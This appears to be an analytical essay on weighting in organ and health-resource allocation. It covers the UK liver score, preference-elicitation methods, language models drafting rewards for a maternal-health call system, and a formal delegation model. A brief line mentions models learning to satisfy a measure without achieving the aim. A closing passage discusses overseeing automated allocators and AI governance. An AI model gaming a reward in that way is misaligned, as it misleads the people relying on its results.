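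This example shows how the limit works by treating the Edinburgh medians as two patients and extending the calculation to 20 years. The figures for years 6 to 20 are invented, and assume that the younger patient is much more likely than the older one to survive those years after a transplant, and somewhat more likely without one.

| Predicted days alive | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
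| Years 1–5 with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Years 1–5 without | 263 | 861 |
| **Gain over 5 years** | **1,336** | **712** |
| Years 6–20 with a transplant (invented) | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Years 6–20 without (invented) | 50 | 500 |
| **Gain over 20 years** | **3,086** | **3,812** |

The ranking reverses, although nothing about either patient has changed. The younger patient ranks first whenever their gain after year five exceeds the older patient's by more than 624 days, which is the older patient's lead at year five.

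Real patients may not differ by that much. Alim, Lawendy and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, used records of 101,770 American patients to estimate how many years of life a transplant adds over a 16-year period. They matched people who had a transplant with similar people who did not. Those aged 30 to 49 gained 6.43 years, and those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.30, a difference of about seven weeks. Patients over 70 gained 3.67 years. Those aged 18 to 29 gained only 4.93, because they lived an average of 7.64 of the 16 years even without a transplant.

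These results suggest that a longer horizon would remove most of the older patients' advantage without putting the youngest first. They are only a rough guide to Britain. The study left out people who died within a year of their transplant, its matched patients had fairly mild disease on average, and it stopped counting at 16 years, when many of the youngest recipients would still have had decades to live.

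Lengthening the horizon would also make it harder to meet another of the scheme's aims, preventing deaths on the waiting list. A patient with 263 days to live is more likely to die waiting than one with 861. A score that sent more livers to patients like the second might gain more years of life overall but also lead to more deaths on the list. The five-year limit served this aim well, although its designers adopted it for lack of data.

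### The case for the scheme

The strongest evidence for the scheme is Allen and colleagues' finding that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, and that patients survived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after transplant did not worsen. The Edinburgh researchers accept that short-term deaths on the list fell, and add that death rates became equal across age groups. Older patients therefore no longer face a higher risk of dying while they wait, which is a success on one reasonable view of fairness.

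Later results are more mixed. In the three years before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. According to the NHS Blood and Transplant review, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent in the periods since, so at least one period was no better than before. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. Survival at 90 days and one year after transplant still showed no significant change.

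The figures also do not show how much of the early improvement came from the score. The same reform replaced regional sharing with a national list, which alone could have brought more livers to very ill patients in regions with few. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this helped, along with a better measure of need. The evidence supports the 2018 reform as a whole much better than it supports the reform's particular objective.

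### Cancer patients and the 2022 update

The score had another fault, which its monitors noticed sooner. It used separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, and it predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Cancer patients therefore appeared to need transplants less, and for about three years they rarely received offers of livers.

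Part of the difficulty was that the original models used old data, from patients who joined the list or had a transplant between 2006 and 2012. By May 2020, NHS Blood and Transplant had found that survival on the list had since improved for most diseases. The scheme's advisers had agreed to regular updates before it began. But when its statisticians refitted the models to newer data, the doctors advising them found the results for patients without cancer implausible.

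A working group then compared 14 versions of the score using data on real patients and donors from 2018–19, and its results paper shows how people fill in a missing weight without stating it. The group rejected four versions because cancer patients ranked first for fewer than 10 percent of livers, although those four had the most predicted years of life. It rejected two others because cancer patients ranked first for more than 21 percent of livers, which was their share of the waiting list. The recommended version produced 3,886 patient-years, against 4,086 for the existing score, and ranked cancer patients first for 82 livers instead of 26. Predicted deaths and removals hardly changed, at 48 against 49.

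In effect, the group accepted a predicted loss of 200 patient-years, about 5 percent, to give cancer patients fairer access. That may well have been the right decision. The estimate depends on predictions of survival on the waiting list, which had already been wrong for these patients, so the true loss could be much smaller. But the scheme's aims did not determine how many years of life to give up for fairer access, and the paper does not state a figure.

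The group acknowledged that the change would also send more livers to older people, because liver cancer patients tend to be older. Under the recommended version, people aged 60 or over got 252 livers, compared with 213 in the transplants surgeons actually performed, and adults under 50 got 131, compared with 156. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022, almost three years after its advisers had agreed to set up the group, using new data that ended in 2016.

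Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped accounted for 19 percent of deceased-donor liver transplants in the year before the scheme began, and 26 percent over the following seven and a half years. Centres allocate most of those livers themselves, so a score designed to create one national ranking has governed a shrinking share of transplants.

### The 2025 review

In April 2025, seven patient organisations told a formal review of the scheme that the five-year limit underestimated the benefit to younger people. Their statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), also asked NHS Blood and Transplant to count quality of life and explain the score more clearly. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early or middle adulthood. A survival score does not count relief from illness like that of one patient in the statement, who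 waited more than three years and by the second year was too ill to work or do much beyond sleep on the sofa.

The review committee presented draft recommendations to patients and the public in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025), a response to draft 11.2, sets out several of them:

- **Age:** the revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- **Quality of life:** a score based on need should include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD.
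- **Objectives:** NHS Blood and Transplant should refine what the scheme is for.
- **Appeals:** patients should be able to challenge their priority, and the process should begin immediately.
- **Transparency:** patients and doctors should have a tool to calculate a patient's score.

The recommendation on age would probably help younger patients. The two Edinburgh groups had the same median UKELD, so a score based on severity alone would rank them about equally. But if the present predictions are right and older patients do die sooner at the same severity, some who would have received a liver under the current score would die waiting. Narayanan and colleagues dislike simply removing age. They would rather collect better data, or constrain the ranking so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, though somebody would have to specify which ages those are.

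Quality of life is harder to add because, according to the draft, there are few validated tools to measure it in these patients. Poor quality of life can also either raise or lower a patient's score. If the score uses it to measure need, a patient who suffers more on the waiting list gains points, as the patient groups want. If the score uses it to value the years after a transplant, as in quality-adjusted life-years, a patient with a lasting disability may lose points. An instruction to "include quality of life" would therefore be another partly known objective.

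An appeal would help patients whom the score treats badly for reasons its designers did not foresee. Britain already allows appeals over who may join the waiting list, but not over priority on it. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whose case the *Financial Times* reported, found out by accident that the score would decide her place. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She learned how the score treated younger patients from an online calculator that a surgeon and his team had built.

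PSC Support complains most seriously about delay, citing the draft to show that advisers had agreed adjustments to the scheme that were still waiting after more than five years. It asks for suitable IT systems and for NHS Blood and Transplant to make the adjustments before or alongside the redesign. It also wants centres to keep control of the livers they now allocate until the new scheme has proved fair, because some doctors use those livers to help patients whom the score disadvantages.

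The review had finished by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds, also co-wrote the Edinburgh study. The announcement gave no start date for a new score, and the allocation policy in force from October 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), still used the existing scheme.

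## Filling in missing weights

The group that revised the British liver score gave up years of life for fairer access without saying how many it was willing to give up. Designers who want to state such a weight can ask people for it or infer it from the choices people make. If they know only a range for the weight, they can say so and work out which rankings hold across the whole range.

### Asking which factor matters more

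The US transplant network used a survey method from the 1970s, the analytic hierarchy process, to help set the weights in its lung score. Participants see two attributes at a time, such as blood type and distance, and say which should count for more if everything else is equal. Anyone may take part, according to a network notice quoted in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026).

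In the standard form of the method, participants also say how many times more important one attribute is than another. Suppose a nurse says that urgency matters twice as much as benefit, and benefit three times as much as distance. A consistent third answer would be that urgency matters six times as much as distance, which gives weights of 0.6 for urgency, 0.3 for benefit and 0.1 for distance. If the nurse says four times instead, no weights fit all three answers, and the method produces compromise weights of about 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12.

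The method assumes that an attribute's importance doesn't depend on how much it varies. But most people would care much more about distance if hospitals were 2,000 miles apart than if they were 20 miles apart. Participants who haven't seen the rating scale for distance therefore can't know how their answers will affect the ranking.

Even ten attributes make 45 pairs, and *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) warns that comparing every pair would ask too much of participants. It also warns that participants could answer strategically. For example, a hospital in a region with many donors could exaggerate the importance of distance to keep organs nearby.

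### Learning weights from choices between patients

People may find it easier to choose between two patients than between two abstract attributes. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried the first approach for kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). They first asked 100 people recruited online which characteristics a kidney policy should and should not take into account. Age came up most often, with 80 in favour and 10 against, though the instructions had used age as an example. Behaviour that affects health came next, with 53 in favour and 5 against.

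A second group of 289 people then chose between imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Each person judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible profiles, for a total of 8,092 choices. The 30-year-old who drank rarely and was otherwise healthy won 94 percent of comparisons, and the 70-year-old who drank daily and was in remission from skin cancer won 6 percent.

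The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose a patient with score *p* over one with score *q* with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). The most popular profile scored 1, and a young light drinker in remission from cancer scored 0.24. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the first over the second 81 percent of the time.

Such scores measure how widely people share a preference better than how strongly they hold it. If everyone slightly preferred a 30-year-old to a 31-year-old, the model would give the older patient a score near zero. Freedman and colleagues likewise caution that a fourfold gap in scores does not mean saving one patient is four times as important as saving another. They used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that produced the same number of transplants.

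In simulations of five years of matching, the tie-breaking rule left the overall share of pairs matched at about 62 percent, but it matched the most popular profile nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of this change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order barely changed the results. That should reassure anyone who doubts the exact weights, but only because breaking a tie requires only a ranking. If an exchange were willing to give up a transplant to favour a particular patient, the size of the gaps between scores would matter a great deal.

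Even the ranking of patients depended on how the researchers fitted the model. When they gave every profile its own score, a 70-year-old with no other problems ranked above a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. When they built the scores from separate effects for age, drinking and health, the younger patient ranked higher, although participants had picked the older one more often. A composite score also combines separate effects, so it can misstate public opinion even if its designers measure each effect well.

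### Asking about results and optimising for them

Zilberstein and colleagues object that these surveys ask people about the means of allocation rather than the ends. Few people can foresee how an extra point for blood type would affect deaths on the waiting list. Their own survey therefore described the results of two whole policies for allocating hearts. For instance, one policy might gain 0.7 more years of life per donor and prevent 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but perform 95 fewer transplants than the other.

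In one survey, 26 people from academic communities answered about 40 questions each. On average, respondents put 0.37 of the weight on years of life gained, 0.28 on survival while waiting and 0.12 on the share of patients who get a transplant. Access for poorer patients and access for those who are biologically hard to match got about 0.1 each, and distance got 0.04. Each person's weights correctly predicted 76 percent of that person's answers to ten further questions. Language models that also read respondents' written explanations did no better than the simple weights.

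The researchers then trained a neural network to allocate hearts according to the average weights, and tested it on records from 2019. It achieved 95 percent of the score possible with perfect foresight, against 66 percent for the current US policy. Some of that gap was inevitable, because they scored both policies using the same weights they had trained the network to follow. The survey also contributed less than the comparison suggests, since a rule that simply gave each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years reached 92 percent.

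Asking about results also has drawbacks. The answers are only as useful as the simulation that links policies to results, and totals leave out claims that people may think an individual has, such as a past donor's claim to priority.

The network has begun to use similar tools. In August 2025, researchers from MIT showed its lung committee a simulator that can quickly test tens of thousands of policies, and a second tool that adjusts a rating scale until it meets a chosen goal for equal access. OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for that month records that the members then had to say what they wanted to equalise. They debated whether access should be equal across heights or across chest sizes. Most thought chest size mattered more medically, but they had better data on height.

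By October the committee was reviewing policies that gave blood type between 0 and 50 percent of the score, each simulated 15 times. More weight on blood type narrowed the gaps in access between blood groups, while total deaths on the waiting list and the median distance organs travelled stayed about the same. Optimisation is useful when it produces results like this, because people who disagree about how much each of those aims matters have less to argue about.

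A member then asked which weight would best reduce the gaps on all three measures of access: the share of candidates who get a transplant, how quickly they get it and the transplant rate. The presenter replied that they could consider how to combine the measures, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplantation Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) for October. To choose a weight that way, the committee would first have to decide how much each measure should count. The simulator was also trained on past placements without separating those that followed the match run from those that departed from it, so its forecasts reflected past rule-breaking.

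Most of the discretion in allocation may lie in setting the weights, with little left to decide afterwards. In the mathematical model in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (2026), the policy that maximises weighted welfare gives each class of patient a fixed priority score and offers each organ to the compatible class with the highest score. This result supports the idea, although real allocation is more complicated than the model.

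### Keeping a range of weights

In the heart survey, the weight on survival while waiting averaged 0.28, but the standard deviation was 0.20, so the average conceals a lot of disagreement. An agency can keep every weight that is consistent with the law and with the answers it has collected, instead of choosing one number. These are called the admissible weights.

Suppose urgency has a weight *w* between 0.3 and 0.7, and benefit has a weight of 1 − *w*. Three patients could accept the same organ.

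| Patient | Urgency rating | Benefit rating | Score if *w* = 0.3 | Score if *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

C comes last at every admissible weight because the other two have higher ratings for both urgency and benefit. A machine can therefore rank C last without making a value judgment, provided people have already agreed on the ratings.

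A's score is 0.3 + 0.6*w* and B's is 0.7 − 0.3*w*, where *w* is the weight on urgency, so B leads when *w* is below about 0.44 and A leads when it is above. A machine that set *w* to the midpoint of 0.5 would give the organ to A, even though nobody had decided that urgency should count that much. It should instead refer the pair to a person with authority to choose, and show that the answer depends on how much urgency matters relative to benefit.

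The person's answer should also constrain later cases. Choosing A implies that *w* is at least 0.44, which narrows the admissible range to between 0.44 and 0.7 and lets the machine decide some later pairs without human review. Without this constraint, two patients with the same ratings could get different answers from different reviewers.

An agency can also narrow the range before any organ arrives by asking an official to choose between imaginary patients. For example, one patient might be rated 0.7 for urgency and 0.3 for benefit, and another the reverse, so that they tie at *w* = 0.5. If the official prefers the more urgent patient, that rules out weights below 0.5 and puts A ahead of B. If the official prefers the other patient, the range is 0.3 to 0.5, and the official has to answer another question because the order of A and B still depends on the weight.

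In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues tested a method of this kind that one of them, Phebe Vayanos, had helped to develop. They recruited 250 people online, kept 193 after attention checks, and asked them to imagine rationing critical-care beds in May 2020. The researchers had used British data to simulate 25 policies that ranked COVID-19 patients by age and days waited. They described each policy by 16 results, including total years of life saved and survival in six age groups.

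The method began with every possible set of weights. After each answer, it removed the sets that did not fit the answer, allowing for some mistakes, and chose the next question to improve the worst result its final recommendation could have for that person. Each participant answered ten questions chosen this way and ten chosen at random, then compared the two resulting policies. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 favoured the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 favoured the other.

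The experiment shows that well-chosen questions reveal more about people's preferences, but not that ten questions are enough. The researchers did not test whether the recommended policy was each participant's favourite of the 25. Participants also disagreed widely, and 128 of the 193 gave a sequence of answers to the adaptive questions that nobody else gave. A hospital can adopt only one policy, even if a tool can find a good one for each participant.

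### Whether worst-case regret is neutral

When an agency has to choose before anyone has narrowed the range of weights, a common proposal is to minimise worst-case regret. The regret of a choice at a given weight is how far its score falls short of the best available score. If A gets the organ, regret is largest at *w* = 0.3, where A scores 0.48 and B would have scored 0.61, a shortfall of 0.13. If B gets the organ, regret is largest at *w* = 0.7, where B scores 0.49 and A would have scored 0.72, a shortfall of 0.23. A gets the organ under this rule because 0.13 is the smaller worst-case regret.

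This rule looks neutral because it does not require anyone to say which weight is most likely or best. It also has some appeal as a compromise, since it minimises the largest complaint that a supporter of any admissible weight could make. Other rules look just as neutral but disagree about A and B. The method that Johnston and colleagues tested favours the option with the best worst-case score, so it picks B, whose lowest score is 0.49 to A's 0.48. Averaging over the range, with every weight counted equally, picks A by 0.60 to 0.55.

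The two worst-case rules agree in some problems. *Delegation without Priors* (2026), a mathematical study of how to limit an agent's choices, notes that minimising worst-case regret in its setting is the same as maximising worst-case utility, because the best possible result is equally good in every state of the world. In the organ example, the best available score rises from 0.61 to 0.72 as *w* goes from 0.3 to 0.7, so the rules can disagree. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) finds that a weighted version of the worst-case-score rule sometimes fails basic tests of reasonable choice. It then studies both expected welfare and regret, so an agency would still have to choose between them.

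Under worst-case regret, adding a patient can also move the organ from one existing patient to another, and that would be hard to defend to a patient. For example, a fourth patient, D, rated 0.1 for urgency and 1.0 for benefit, scores 0.73 when *w* is 0.3, which raises A's worst-case regret to 0.25. B's stays at 0.23 and D's is 0.35, so the organ goes to B instead of A.

The result also depends on the limits of the range. If the law allowed weights from 0.2 to 0.6, A's worst-case regret would be 0.22 and B's would be 0.14, so B would win without a fourth patient.

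Using worst-case regret is therefore a value choice, and whoever has authority over the weights should make that choice openly. The figure is more useful for sorting cases by who should decide them. When the best option has a worst-case regret of 0.01, the missing weight matters little and a machine could reasonably decide, but at 0.13 a person should.

### Language models that turn priorities into rewards

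Officials rarely state a weight. They say things like "put older patients first". Since 2024, researchers have tried using language models to turn such instructions into numbers. Much of this work concerns a telephone service in India.

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of the women stop listening, and health workers have time to phone only a few each week. Since April 2022, a system called SAHELI has chosen which women the workers call. It has served more than 350,000 mothers, according to Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*.

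SAHELI treats the task as a restless bandit, a problem in which a planner repeatedly divides a limited resource among people whose situations change whether or not they receive it. A mother counts as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The system predicts how a call would change her chances of being engaged, and it counts a reward of 1 for each week a mother is engaged. It then gives every mother a priority score called a Whittle index, which is the smallest bonus for *not* calling her that would make calling and not calling equally valuable. The mothers with the highest scores get the calls.

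The reward sets priorities the way weights do in a composite score. In a simplified version that looks only one week ahead, suppose a call would raise Meena's chance of being engaged from 20 to 50 percent and Devi's from 30 to 50 percent. Meena comes first because her gain is 30 percentage points and Devi's is 20. If an official doubles the reward for mothers on low incomes and only Devi qualifies, her gain counts as 40 points and she comes first.

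Good evidence supports the standard system. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, calls scheduled by a restless bandit reduced the loss of engagement by 32 percent compared with no calls. Calling mothers in rotation reduced it by 5 percent, which could have been chance. A later study also found a difference in health behavior. Among the 1,554 mothers who completed an interview, 31 percent of those whom the system had selected and health workers had called were taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24 percent of similar mothers who got no call.

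But the standard reward values every mother's engagement equally, and ARMMAN sometimes wants to favour particular groups. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write rewards for this purpose. The model was given an instruction in plain English and a list of the facts recorded about each mother, and it wrote several possible rewards as computer code. A simulator showed which groups would benefit under each one. The model then picked the reward that seemed to fit the instruction best and used it as a starting point for another round.

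Researchers tried 16 instructions on a simulation built from the records of 7,668 mothers. On a scale where random calls score 0 and a reward written by a person scores 1, the model's rewards averaged 0.93 and the standard reward 0.57. The model did worst at identifying the right group when the instruction was vague. For example, the researchers used "Technically Challenged" in one task to mean mothers who relied on a husband's or relative's phone, but one of the model's rewards also favoured mothers who could not read and those who took calls in the evening. These are reasonable guesses, but each would send help to different people.

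Instructions that named two groups caused a more serious problem. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found in *Balancing Act* that the method sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes chose a reward that was worse for both groups than another it had already written. It could also harm people the instruction did not mention. For example, a request to favour low-income mothers took benefits away from well-educated mothers. Adding a request to avoid such side effects barely reduced them and wiped out the gains for the groups meant to benefit.

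In the revised version, the language model proposes rewards but does not choose among them. A separate program scores each proposal for each group and applies a rule that the user has picked. Suppose one reward improves engagement by 30 percent for older mothers and 2 percent for those on low incomes, while another improves it by 14 and 12 percent. A rule that adds the gains picks the first, and a rule that prioritises the worse-off group picks the second. In simulations, this version roughly doubled the gains for the favoured groups, and it cut side effects by about two-thirds when the user asked for that. The user now has to make the value choice, which is an improvement because the language model previously made it unpredictably.

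Some later work instead avoids asking officials for a weight, which Xiong and Tambe (2025) present as an advantage of their method, *VORTEX*. They keep the original objective and have a language model add a bonus for the official's stated preference, adjusting it after each simulated round. In one of their examples, a round lowers the main objective from 82.4 to 80.7 and raises coverage of the favoured group from 22 to 27.5 percent. An official who stops after that round has accepted that trade. By the paper's own mathematics, every efficient compromise between the two aims corresponds to some weight, so the method leaves the weight implicit rather than removing it. Officials can still make the choice if they see both figures after each round, but not if they see only the final list of calls.

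Researchers have also tried to make the language models themselves more reliable. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) fine-tunes a model on people's choices between rewards. It warns that public-health instructions are often ambiguous and that small datasets raise the risk of a model learning to satisfy the measure without achieving the aim. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests another training method on the same Indian data, again in simulation. In *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia*, Trabelsi, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use language models to bring experts' knowledge into plans for where to build health facilities.

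None of this work shows that a language model can safely set priorities for real patients. Behari and colleagues never deployed their system, and the 2026 review of SAHELI mentions using language models to steer allocation only as follow-on research. The simulations support a narrower use, in which the model drafts several rewards, a simulator shows who gains and loses under each, and an official picks one.

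### Whether a survey can authorise a weight

The main objection to all these methods is that they measure preferences, and having a preference doesn't give anyone the right to decide. The 289 people who compared kidney patients had no authority over those patients. Most wanted heavy drinkers to rank lower, but a legislature might reasonably refuse to count drinking against patients, however many people supported it.

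Freedman and colleagues accept much of this. They do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, and would want patients, donors and hospital staff to take part in setting them. They are also unsure what mix of people would be right, since medical training does little to help anyone judge whether a patient with young children should come first. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) report interviews with 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. They add that a model can be unreliable if its form does not match how people reason about such choices.

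The best reply is that a survey does not need to confer authority, because a legislature or board already has it. The formula will contain some weight whether or not anyone holds a survey, and a board can choose that weight better if it knows what patients and the public think than if it relies on its members' impressions. Publishing the survey also makes the board easier to challenge, since anyone can see where the board departed from the results and ask why.

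This reply is convincing as long as the board itself decides. It fails if survey results go straight into the software, or if the board treats them as settling the matter. A survey can help a board choose among the weights the law permits, but it cannot make other weights lawful. If the law allows *w* between 0.3 and 0.7 and the public favours 0.8, setting *w* to 0.8 is still an error.

A survey also cannot resolve a real division of opinion. Suppose half the respondents put the weight on urgency at 0.35 and half at 0.6. The average, 0.475, gives the organ to A, although half the respondents would have given it to B. The board should vote on the weight and give its reasons.

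## A formal model of how much authority to delegate

A board that votes on a weight still has to decide how much discretion to give whoever handles the individual cases. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s with a simple model in which the agent (here, the case handler) knows more than the principal (the board) but wants something slightly different. They had human agents in mind, and some of the model's assumptions don't hold for machines.

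### A fixed rule or a free hand

Suppose a health ministry holds a reserve of an antiviral drug and must decide what share to send to a region with an outbreak. The right share is θ, a number between 0 and 1, and only the regional office knows it. The office prefers to hold extra stock, so it would choose θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. With a bias of 0.1, an office that needs 30 percent of the reserve would take 40 percent.

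The ministry's loss is the square of the gap between the share it sends and the right share, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The ministry cannot pay the office to choose better and can only decide which shares the office may choose from. The economist Bengt Holmström posed the problem in this form in work including *On The Theory of Delegation*.

If the office can choose any share, which economists call full delegation, the ministry's loss is always *b*². If the ministry instead sets one share in advance, its best choice is the average value of θ, and its expected loss is the variance of θ. The ministry incurs this second loss because it ignores the office's knowledge, while *b*² is the loss from relying on the office's preferences. Full delegation is therefore better than a fixed rule when *b*² is smaller than the variance.

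If every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. Full discretion is then better if the bias is below about 0.29.

### The best cap

The ministry can also let the office choose freely up to a cap, *c*. The office then takes θ + *b* when that is below the cap and takes *c* otherwise. The loss is *b*² when θ is below *c* − *b*, and (*c* − θ)² when θ is above it. Averaging over all values of θ gives

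expected loss = *b*²(*c* − *b*) + [(1 − *c*)³ + *b*³]/3.

The derivative of this expression with respect to the cap *c* is *b*² − (1 − *c*)². It is zero when *c* = 1 − *b*, so that is the best cap for any bias *b* between 0 and ½. The expected loss at that cap is *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

The result also makes sense without calculus. With a cap of 1 − *b*, the office reaches the cap whenever θ is between 1 − 2*b* and 1. The average right share in those cases is also 1 − *b*, so the office gets the right share on average.

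| Bias | Best cap | Loss with a fixed rule | Loss with full delegation | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.1, nearly all the gain comes from delegating at all, and the cap adds little. A cap of 0.8 gives the same loss as no cap, 0.010, and a tighter cap of 0.7 raises it to 0.015. At a bias of 0.3, delegation beats a fixed rule only if it is capped. Uncapped delegation is worse than the fixed rule, while capped delegation is much better. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the ministry can no longer benefit from the office's knowledge and should send half.

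Melumad and Shibano (1991) showed in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* that this cap is the best rule without randomness. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the ministry could not do better even if it randomized its responses to the office's reports.

### When a cap is the wrong limit

The best limit depends on which values of θ are likely. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example that can be applied to the ministry. Suppose the right share is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the bias is again 0.1. If the ministry permits only those two shares, the office always picks the right one, so the loss is zero. Even when the right share is 0.4 and the office would like 0.5, it picks 0.4 because 0.9 is further away. The best cap, 0.9, would let the office take 0.5 in that case, for an expected loss of 0.005.

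Such cases matter less when the two sides nearly agree. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that permitting a continuous range of choices is best when preferences are close enough. *Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) found that a cap is best for any smooth distribution of θ if the bias is small enough, though how small it must be depends on the distribution.

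A ministry facing a new disease may have no idea which values of θ are likely. *Delegation without Priors* considers such a principal, who wants to limit the worst possible loss. Among rules that don't use chance, full delegation is best when the bias is at most 0.5, and a fixed choice of 0.5 is best when it is larger. A cap doesn't help, because the agent can still deviate by its full bias at some value of θ.

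Drawing the limits at random would reduce the worst expected loss. At a bias of 0.5, the best random rule lowers it from 0.25 to about 0.17. But at a bias of 0.1, the improvement is less than one part in 5,000, which hardly justifies having to explain to a region that its low limit was drawn at random.

Allocation usually involves several decisions at once, which helps the principal. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) studies an agent who wants too much of everything. When the bias is at least 0.5, no decision is worth delegating on its own, but the principal can fix the total and let the agent divide it.

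Suppose the office distributes the drug to two towns whose needs are independent, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If the ministry fixes both towns' amounts at 0.5, the expected loss is 0.167. If it fixes only the total, at 1, the office's desire for more of the drug doesn't affect how it divides that total, and it gives more to the town that needs more. The expected loss falls to 0.083, however large the office's bias.

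An organ allocator is in much the same position, because it cannot hand out more livers than donors provide. It would do no harm if it overvalued every transplant equally, but it would if it overvalued only one group's.

### The ally principle

In the model, the best cap rises as the bias falls. Political scientists make a similar prediction about legislatures, called the ally principle, that a legislature gives more discretion to an agent whose preferences are closer to its own. The model also predicts more delegation when the right policy is harder to foresee, because the variance of θ is larger.

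David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran developed the best-known version for the US Congress in *Delegating Powers* (1999). In their account, Congress weighs the effort of writing detailed policy itself against the control it loses by leaving details to an agency. They examined about 250 major laws passed after the Second World War and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president came from the other party, and tended to give more in complicated fields.

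In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan found a similar pattern in state Medicaid laws. Legislatures at odds with the governor wrote more detailed laws, mainly where legislators had the capacity to do so.

This is reasonable evidence that legislators behave as the principle predicts, but weaker evidence that they set discretion at the right level. Party is only a rough measure of bias, and the length of a law is a rough measure of how much it leaves open. Political conflict might also lengthen laws for other reasons, such as adding special provisions to win votes.

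The principle is hard to apply to software. A legislature can guess an official's preferences from their party or career, but a scoring model has neither. The closest equivalent to an ally is a model that has done well on cases where people already know the right answer.

### When nobody knows the bias

The model assumes that the principal knows *b*. In an automated allocator, *b* is a misspecification, which its designers would presumably have removed if they had known its size and direction. For example, nobody intended the British liver score to disadvantage cancer patients.

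When the bias *b* is unknown, the loss from full delegation is the average of *b*², which can be large even if the average of *b* is zero. If the bias is equally likely to be +0.3 or −0.3, the loss is 0.09, slightly worse than under a fixed rule. The agency can do much better than either by setting a floor of 0.3 and a cap of 0.7. The floor has no effect when the bias is upward, and the cap has no effect when it is downward, so the expected loss is 0.054, the same as if the agency had known the direction of the bias.

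Not knowing the size of the bias is more serious. An agency might know only an upper limit on it. *Delegation without Priors* shows that if such an agency wants to limit its worst-case loss, it should design for the largest bias it thinks possible. Each test that rules out a large bias therefore justifies wider discretion.

Misspecification also tends to vary across cases, whereas the model assumes the agent has the same bias in every case. Suppose a system has no bias for 95 percent of patients and a bias of 0.5 for the other 5 percent. The average loss is 0.0125, far below the 0.083 of a fixed rule, so the usual test favours full delegation. But the loss for the 5 percent is 0.25, three times their loss under a fixed rule. The agency should look for such groups before relying on an average, and keep their cases out of the system if it finds any.

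Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws a similar comparison with government agencies, which know more than the legislatures that create them and may have different aims. Caputo notes that procedural duties, such as giving reasons, let a court check a decision it could not have made itself. Caputo is also hopeful that people will learn to inspect an AI system's workings more closely than anyone can inspect an official's, which would reveal more about the system's bias. The comparison does not yet provide a rule for how much to delegate, and Caputo leaves formal rules to later work.

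### An agent without a career

Legislatures use threats as well as caps to control human agents. An official who departs too far from the legislature's wishes may lose a budget or a job, and the fear of this keeps the bias down. Threats cannot influence a points table, so they have to be aimed at the firms and committees that build allocators, which have contracts and reputations to lose.

An official with a career to protect may behave better during an inspection, but a fixed formula gives the same answer whether or not it is being inspected. An agency can therefore measure the formula's bias by running thousands of old cases through it, which it could never do with an official. A cap works equally well on officials and formulas because it removes options rather than relying on fear or ambition.

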